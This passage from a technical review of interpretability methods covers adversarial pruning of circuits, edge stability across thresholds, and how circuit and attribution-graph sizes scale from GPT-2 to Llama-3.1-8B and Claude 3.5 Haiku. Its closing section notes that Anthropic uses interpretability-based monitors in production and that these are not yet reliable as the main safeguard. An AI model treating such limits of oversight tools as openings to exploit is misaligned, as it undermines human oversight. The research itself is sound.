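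In another of their examples, a pruned graph reaches the right answer without a step that the model needs. The prompt is "< u , v", which the model should continue with ">". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the pruned graph, the probability stayed at about 1 under the plain test but fell to 0.021 under the adversarial test, much closer to the full model's result.

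Graphs from plain pruning were often more accurate than the full model, reaching nearly 100%. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as further evidence that such graphs omit competing computations. They believe the same problem affects any method that finds important nodes by masking the rest without an adversary, which would include much of the earlier work on circuits. Edge Pruning clearly fits this description, and ACDC arguably does too.

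This is a plausible concern, but they did not test it on attention heads or transcoder features. Outperforming the model is also not a reliable sign of the problem, since their adversarially pruned graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 in the plain test. Both versions reward a high probability for the right word rather than a match with the model. ACDC and Edge Pruning normally use the KL divergence, which penalises overconfidence. A graph that gives "her" 0.895 instead of 0.586 has a divergence of at least 0.32. But measuring the KL divergence for only one combination of ablations does not solve the underlying problem, because parts that cancel each other out can still be pruned together.

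Bushnaq and colleagues want this robustness so that they can combine explanations of single prompts. If one set of subcomponents explains the first prompt and another set explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this requirement, a researcher could match the model perfectly on those prompts with a lookup table, by inventing one component per prompt that produces the model's answer.

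How much robustness to demand is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the whole model is robust only against a weak adversary. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, and 25 after 160 steps. They do not think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit tiny, accidental effects of parts that play no real role. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform. Even moderate robustness makes a graph harder to read. The adversarially pruned graph for "her" has 25 times as many nodes as the plain one, and the team did not try to interpret all of it.

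### Measuring how stable an edge is

Attribution graphs also depend on the pruning thresholds. Parekh turns this dependence into a measure of uncertainty for each edge:

stability = number of settings in which the edge survives / total number of settings

An edge that survives in every setting has a stability of 1 and belongs to the core. Edges that survive in at least half of the settings, but not all, are contingent, and the rest count as noise. With nine settings, an edge that survives in six has a stability of 0.67 and is contingent, while one that survives in three has a stability of 0.33 and is noise.

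The choice of settings matters because if each stricter graph is contained in the next looser one, the core is the strictest graph and calculating it adds nothing. This happened on all 50 Gemma prompts when Parekh raised both thresholds together. With the nine settings that moved the thresholds in opposite directions, the core matched one of the individual graphs on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

Parekh then tested whether core nodes affect the model's output. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced their activations with values from a prompt that has a different answer and measured how far the logits shifted towards that answer. The results were:

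- **All nodes that appeared under any setting:** 34.2.
- **Core nodes:** 19.4.
- **The same number of random nodes:** 6.8.
- **The same number of other nodes with similar influence:** 1.6.

The core nodes clearly matter more than would be expected by chance. Strangely, the nodes with similar influence did worse than random ones. This could be an accident, since there were only 20 prompts, but it is a reason not to equate influence with causal effect.

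A stable edge is not necessarily important. In a smaller analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The contingent edges in that analysis carried 45% of the total influence, so a diagram showing only the core may leave out much of the computation. Even an edge labelled as noise may be a real but weak connection.

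Stability across thresholds also cannot reveal errors in the starting graph. Parekh pruned the same graph repeatedly and did not vary the transcoder. On the Copenhagen prompt, for example, the per-layer graph shows mutual reinforcement that no pruning of the cross-layer graph could reveal. Finding such differences would require a second transcoder. Its features would be different, so researchers would have to compare the roles of groups of features instead of matching individual edges.

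### Testing influence by intervening on the model

Influence is calculated from the replacement model, so it needs to be checked against the original model. The Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs did this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the size of the actual change was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a strong influence but no effect, or a weak influence but a large effect.

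With a correlation of 0.72, influence is a good guide to which features to examine more closely. It is less reliable for any single edge, because it accounts for only about half of the variation in ranks (0.72² ≈ 0.52). It also reflects only the size of an effect, not its sign. Predictions are less accurate across many layers because errors grow with each one.

Some of the agreement is also built into the method. During these interventions, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, which activates feature C. Suppressing A will then almost automatically reduce B, because the edge between them comes from the same fixed weights. A better test of the graph is whether C and the output change as well.

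To change the output, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, usually −1 but sometimes −5, rather than just switch them off. When they inserted a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often made it much stronger than normal. They suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Error nodes and features missing from a supernode could both contribute.

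This makes positive results harder to interpret. A transcoder feature never has a negative activation in normal use, so the intervention puts the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. The answer may change only because the intervention disrupted the model's computation. Birardi and Paulo's control experiment shows that this risk is real, since suppressing random features usually removed the original answer too.

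For these reasons, the Anthropic researchers treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. A useful hypothesis predicts both what should change and what should stay the same. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path to "basketball" starts from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". If the paths are parallel, suppressing one should weaken the answer but leave the other path mostly intact, and the researchers found that it did.

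Arithmetic allows more precise predictions, because the graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the estimate and the last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate was mostly unaffected and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change in both tests, but predicted the new digit only in the first.

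## Whether readable graphs stay small in larger and deeper models

Most of the graphs described so far come from small models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and the research model that Ameisen and colleagues use for most of their measurements has 18. A larger model's graph can stay readable because the computation behind one behaviour stays about the same size as the model grows, or because researchers prune harder and accept a graph that explains less. Telling these apart requires knowing both the graph's size and how much it explains.

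### What one percent of the edges means

Papers on component graphs often give a circuit's size as a percentage of all edges. The total number of edges grows so quickly with model size that the same percentage can mean a few hundred edges in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

The number of edges depends only on the number of layers, L, and the number of attention heads per layer, H. A head or MLP block in layer 5 can receive an edge from the token vectors and from every head and MLP block in layers 1 to 4, which makes 1 + 4(H + 1) possible sources. Each head takes these edges at three separate inputs, and the MLP block takes them at one. The MLP block also receives an edge from each head in its own layer, and the output receives one from everything. Adding this up over all layers gives:

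edges = (3H + 1) × [L + (H + 1) × L(L − 1) / 2] + HL + L(H + 1) + 1

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this is 37 × 870 + 144 + 156 + 1 = 32,491, the number Hanna and colleagues report.

| Layers × heads per layer | Example | Edges | 1% of the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 325 |
| 24 × 12 | GPT-2 small with twice the depth (hypothetical) | 134,245 | 1,342 |
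| 32 × 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,592,881 | 15,929 |
| 40 × 40 | CodeLlama-13B | 3,877,661 | 38,777 |

Doubling the depth alone roughly quadruples the number of edges, because twice as many parts can each receive edges from about twice as many earlier parts. A circuit with 1% of the edges would have about 325 in GPT-2 small and 15,900 in Llama-3.1-8B, 49 times as many. To get a circuit of 325 edges from Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher would have to keep only 0.02% of its edges.

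### Circuits grow with the model, but more slowly than the graph

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model and task, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Circuits in larger models generally had more nodes. The correlation between model size and number of nodes was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both the John and Mary task and verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing between "he" and "she".

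These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia has only six models in this size range, and with six data points, only the greater-than result would be statistically significant by the usual test. The node counts are also averaged over all of training, including early stages when the models could not yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues describe circuits from those stages as generally not meaningful.

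Their search may also have exaggerated the growth. It considered only circuits with at most 5% of a model's edges. If each head has three inputs, that limit is about 180 edges in the smallest model and 80,000 in the largest. If the smallest model needed more than 180 edges to reach 80%, the search could not have found a circuit that did.

The algorithm changed much less than the number of nodes did. On the John and Mary task, some heads detect that a name is repeated, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and a last group of heads copies the right name or suppresses the wrong one. To measure how much each step matters, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by that of ablating every head that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50% in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step. There were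 small differences between models. For example, duplicate-token heads, one of the types that detect repetition, appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in the 160-million-parameter model's.

A diagram with one box per role would therefore have stayed about the same size across these models, though the boxes would have contained more heads. This is the best evidence that grouping can keep a graph readable as a model grows. But all four tasks are easy enough for small models, and the larger models ended up hardly any better at them. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may show a different pattern.

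### Edge counts in the Pythia copying study

In the copying circuits studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, ACDC kept 29 to 32% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.5 to 3.2% in the largest, depending on how common the words were. But converting these percentages into edge counts, using the details they report, shows that the circuits grew from about 400 edges to between 2,000 and 2,600.

The table shows the circuits they used to choose the threshold τ for each model. Their graphs have fewer edges than the formula above gives, because they count one input per head instead of three. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP block of a layer also run in parallel, so no edges connect them.

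| Parameters | Layers × heads | Edges in the full graph | Share kept | Edges kept | τ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 0.00158 | 0.24 |
| 160 million | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| 410 million | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| 1 billion | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 941 | 0.00158 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

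The number of edges kept follows the size of the full graph rather than the number of parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter one, and its circuit is less than a third of the size. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models have identical full graphs, but the larger model has the smaller circuit. That difference may come from the threshold τ, since moving it by one step typically changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

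The five graphs have 56, 158, 410, 146 and 410 nodes, and ACDC kept between five and nine edges per node in each. The circuits grew roughly in line with the number of heads and MLP blocks, while the number of possible edges grew with the square of that number. If the same ratio held in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, which has 1,058 nodes, the copying circuit would have about 5,000 to 9,000 edges, a small share of the graph but far too many to read.

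The larger models' circuits also match the full model less well, with a divergence that rises from 0.24 to 0.50. Part of the reason is probably the way ACDC works. It limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, and a larger graph allows more deletions. Two pairs of models had the same threshold, which makes them easier to compare:

- At τ = 0.00158, the full graph of the 1-billion-parameter model has 7.6 times as many edges as that of the smallest model. The circuit has 2.2 times as many edges, and its divergence is twice as high.
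- At τ = 0.00063, the full graph of the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 7 times as many edges as that of the 160-million-parameter model. The circuit has 1.5 times as many edges, and its divergence is 1.8 times as high.

So in this study the circuits stayed fairly small partly because they explained less. It is unclear how much larger they would have to be to match the smaller models' divergence. The increase could be considerable, since even in GPT-2 small the last few percent of faithfulness can require a large part of the graph.

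A single circuit also describes a model less reliably as models grow. Two ACDC runs on the same kind of words shared 79% of their combined edges in the smallest model but only 39% in the largest. Edges that appear for every set of words fall from 65.5% of all the edges found in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, and the share of the circuits' accuracy they recover falls from about 71% to 14%. Keeping the edges that appear for most sets of words produces a larger graph but recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

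### Circuits in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B choose gendered words after prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't". Like Tigges and colleagues, they used EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance. They increased the circuit size in steps of 10,000 edges. They call the resulting circuits quite small, because 10,000 edges are under 1% of the graph in these models and 100,000 are under 7%.

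These circuits are a small share of the full graph. But 10,000 edges would be almost a third of GPT-2 small's whole graph, and a person spending five seconds on each edge would need 14 hours to read them. Because of its step size, the search would have missed any faithful circuit with fewer than 10,000 edges, so the true minimum could be much lower.

Circuits of this size can also work on tasks other than the one used to find them. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for stating a person's gender recovered on average 77% of the performance on other sets of gender questions and 73% on pronoun prediction. One circuit based on stereotypes ("the nurse") was fully faithful on questions that already contained a gendered pronoun. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the model's stereotypes and its knowledge of word meanings are closely entangled. The circuits' size may also have contributed, but size alone does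 not make a circuit general. In the same family of models, Rai and colleagues found circuits with 5% of the edges, about 80,000, that failed completely on an unrelated task.

A larger model does not always need a larger circuit for a simple task. CodeLlama-13B is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, but Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits of similar size in both. Their two CodeLlama circuits for evaluating logical expressions have 1,041 and 1,464 edges, and their John and Mary circuits in GPT-2 small kept about 3.4% of the edges, or some 1,100. The tasks differ, so this comparison does not show that circuit size is independent of model size. Each CodeLlama circuit covers only one prompt format. The two share 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges, so together they have about 1,850.

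The search method may explain much of the difference between 1,000 edges and 10,000. EAP-IG needs far less computation than the trained masks of Bhaskar and colleagues, but it can miss small circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried it on their copying task, keeping the top-scoring edges up to the number ACDC had kept. In the three largest Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC. The top-scoring edges may not connect to each other, so a more careful selection might have done better.

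ACDC is too slow for models of this size. Even for the Pythia models, the full set of circuit searches took about 736 GPU-hours. Researchers rely more on estimated scores as models grow, so a large edge count may reflect the search method as well as the model.

### Active features and reconstruction errors

The closest thing to a comparison of attribution graphs across scale is between the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied. The table shows their largest transcoder for each model. A normalised reconstruction error of 0% would mean that the transcoder matched the model's MLP outputs perfectly.

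| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the smaller model's, and 2.7 times as many are active on each token. That makes about seven times as many possible edges for a prompt of the same length. Yet its reconstruction error is almost twice as high, so more of the model's activity ends up in error nodes. On these figures, the larger model's graphs are bigger and less complete before pruning.

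This comparison can't isolate the effect of model size, because Ameisen and colleagues trained the two transcoders on different kinds of text and with different sparsity settings. A larger transcoder would probably have reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, since every increase in size they tried had done so. Nobody knows how many features would bring the error down to 11.5%.

Researchers also partly choose the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because early tests suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they made the sparsity penalty stricter as the transcoder grew, to keep the number of active features from rising. Researchers can therefore keep the starting graph at almost any size, but a stricter limit generally increases the reconstruction error.

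A larger model's features can be easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues presented their addition results for Claude 3.5 Haiku because its patterns were clearer than the 18-layer model's. The 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise, perhaps because it is slightly worse at addition (98.6% correct, compared with 100%). A model that does a task well may have a clearer graph, even if the graph has more nodes.

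### Path length in deeper models

A deeper model can have longer chains of features, which are harder to follow. To measure chain length, Ameisen and colleagues group the input tokens' influence on the output by the number of steps it takes. In the example graph from the section on influence, the token's total influence is 0.89, of which 0.65 reaches the output in two steps and 0.24 in three, so the average path length is (0.65 × 2 + 0.24 × 3) / 0.89, or about 2.3.

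The cross-layer graph of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" also averages 2.3, by coincidence. The per-layer graph, which repeats "Copenhagen" from layer to layer, averages 3.7.

Shorter paths are easier to read and less fragile. If the transcoder did not learn one feature in a chain of seven Copenhagen features, or pruning removed it, the reader cannot trace the path back past the gap. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. A cross-layer feature avoids the problem because it replaces the chain with a single feature.

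However, a cross-layer graph may leave out steps that the model really takes, such as the mutual reinforcement between the Copenhagen and Denmark features. With more layers, a cross-layer feature can replace a longer series of repetitions, which saves more nodes, but the transcoder can also skip more real steps.

Path length also affects coverage, because the unexplained share adds up at every step. If every step explains the same share of a node's input, a replacement score of 0.6 requires each step to explain:

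- 80% with an average path of 2.3 steps
- 87% with 3.7 steps
- 93% with 7 steps

If paths became three times as long in a deeper model, the transcoder would have to cut the unexplained share per step from 20% to 7% to keep the same replacement score. But paths may not get longer, because every layer can read directly from all earlier ones through the residual stream. A model with 80 layers could still solve an easy task in three steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared path lengths between types of transcoder in one model, not between models of different depth.

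### What cross-layer transcoders cost in deeper models

Cross-layer features shorten paths, but they need many more output weights as models get deeper. A per-layer feature needs one set of output weights, while a cross-layer feature needs one for its own layer and one for each later layer, which averages about half the number of layers in the model. A 20-layer model has 210 combinations of reading and writing layers, and an 80-layer model has 3,240. If every layer has the same number of features, making the model four times deeper therefore multiplies the output weights by about 15, even if its width stays the same.

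Ameisen and colleagues estimate what this would cost for two of Google's Gemma 2 models:

- For the model with 2 billion parameters, a transcoder with 2 million features and a billion training tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU.
- For the model with 9 billion parameters, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours.

The second figure is 18 times as high for a model with about 4.5 times as many parameters, mostly because it assumes more features and more training data. A large company can easily afford either. Lindsey and colleagues describe memory as a further obstacle for independent researchers. A cross-layer transcoder has to train on all layers at once, and for larger models it soon needs more than the eight GPUs in a typical server. Storing the activations for a billion training tokens takes over 130 terabytes even for a Llama model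 with one billion parameters.

This is one reason public work on attribution graphs has concentrated on small models. In August 2025, the *circuit-tracer* library supported models with one, two and four billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues note that the behaviours and mechanisms found in such models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive design, the incremental cross-layer transcoder, in which features share the weights that write to a given layer. On GPT-2, these transcoders performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. Adding a direct linear connection from input to output brought their performance close to that of full cross-layer transcoders.

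Graphs of neurons don't require a trained transcoder. *ADAG* repeated its analysis on Qwen3 32B, a model with four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, without training one. But these graphs tend to need heavy pruning, so the difficulty becomes reading the graph rather than building it.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Even a complete graph may predict the original model's behaviour poorly if the replacement model responds differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the 18-layer model by making the same change, such as altering one feature's activation, at one token position in both the original model and its adjusted copy. They then compared how the activations changed in later layers.

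One layer later, the two models' responses were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, where 0 would mean identical responses. Both measures got considerably worse with every further layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause these errors. In the original model, these factors adjust when a vector grows, which dampens the effect of a change.

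The largest transcoders, with the most features, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and clearly worse at predicting its size, although they reconstruct the unaltered model better. Per-layer transcoders performed similarly overall. Their squared error was smaller after one layer, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a prediction about what happens ten layers later. Errors can build up over more layers in a deeper model, so the problem could be worse there, but the test covered only this model. Many interventions did work as the graphs predicted, which seems to conflict with these results. Those interventions mostly checked whether a group of features or an answer became stronger or weaker, which is much easier to predict correctly.

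### Long prompts

Larger models are also used on longer prompts, and prompt length can increase graph size more than model size does. At 235 active features per token, the graph for a 2,000-token prompt would have 470,000 feature nodes and about 50 billion possible edges, 10,000 times as many edges as for a 20-token prompt. If pruning kept a tenth of the nodes, 47,000 would remain.

Cutting off the earlier part of the prompt is risky. In the *ADAG* team's tests on Llama 3.1 8B with texts of up to 128 tokens, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on an earlier token more than half the time. For graphs of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a few positions would dominate or the computation would be spread across many. If a few positions dominate, pruning could still produce a small graph that explains most of the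 output.

*DifFRACT* shows one way to handle many positions, though in an image generator, FLUX.1, rather than a language model. FLUX.1 processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions at once. A typical graph for a single image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Many of these are the same feature at different positions, so *DifFRACT* merges each feature's copies into one node and adds up their effects. This leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning with the usual thresholds reduces the graph to roughly 400 nodes and 27,000 to 41,000 edges, which is still too many to read.

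Merging positions preserves a feature's total effect but can hide effects that cancel out, as with any supernode. In language, it can also remove information that the explanation depends on. On the John and Mary task, the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice, which a diagram can't show if it merges both occurrences into one node. *DifFRACT* records where each merged feature is active, so a reader can look up the positions, but the edges no longer distinguish between them.

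The researchers also limit computing time by tracing the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100. They assign the influence of features beyond this limit to a special kind of error node. The limit keeps computing time constant as the number of positions grows, but more of the influence can then end up in these error nodes.

### Comparing graphs at a fixed size

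A graph's size alone is weak evidence of whether a larger model is harder to explain, because size depends partly on the pruning method. A fixed threshold can even shrink the graph as the computation becomes more complex. *ADAG*, for example, keeps only neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the output it is tracing. Suppose 100 neurons in a small model contribute 1% each, so the graph keeps them all. If a larger model spreads the same effect evenly over 300 neurons, each contributes about 0.33% and the graph keeps none of them.

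A threshold based on cumulative influence instead keeps adding nodes until they account for a set share of the total, so the graph grows as influence spreads out. At a node threshold of 0.7, the acronym graph of the 18-layer model has 27 nodes, while Patel and colleagues' graphs of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, have around 585 features. The prompts also differ, and Patel and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, so the additional layers may explain little of this gap.

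A direct test would fix graph size and measure coverage. Researchers could train several models that differ only in depth, build the same kind of transcoder for each, prune every graph to 50 nodes, and compare the replacement scores. The comparison would show whether readable graphs explain just as much in deeper models or stay readable by explaining less. None of the studies described here does this. Tigges and colleagues fix coverage and measure size, in models that differ in width as well as depth. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, both size and coverage vary.

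The test would also need to include prompts that researchers chose without regard to whether the graphs worked. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention patterns were not the crux of the computation. They report many other cases in which frozen attention patterns made the graph "essentially useless". Lindsey and colleagues likewise could not trace the important circuits in many cases because error nodes were so common. A comparison of only successful graphs would not show whether such failures are more frequent in larger models.

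### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2026, the Anthropic team that had developed attribution graphs moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the joint overview, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and was making better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production.

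This decision fits the difficulties described above, but it reflects a judgement about where to spend research time and does not measure how much graphs of larger models leave out. The text-based tools also have limits, and the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
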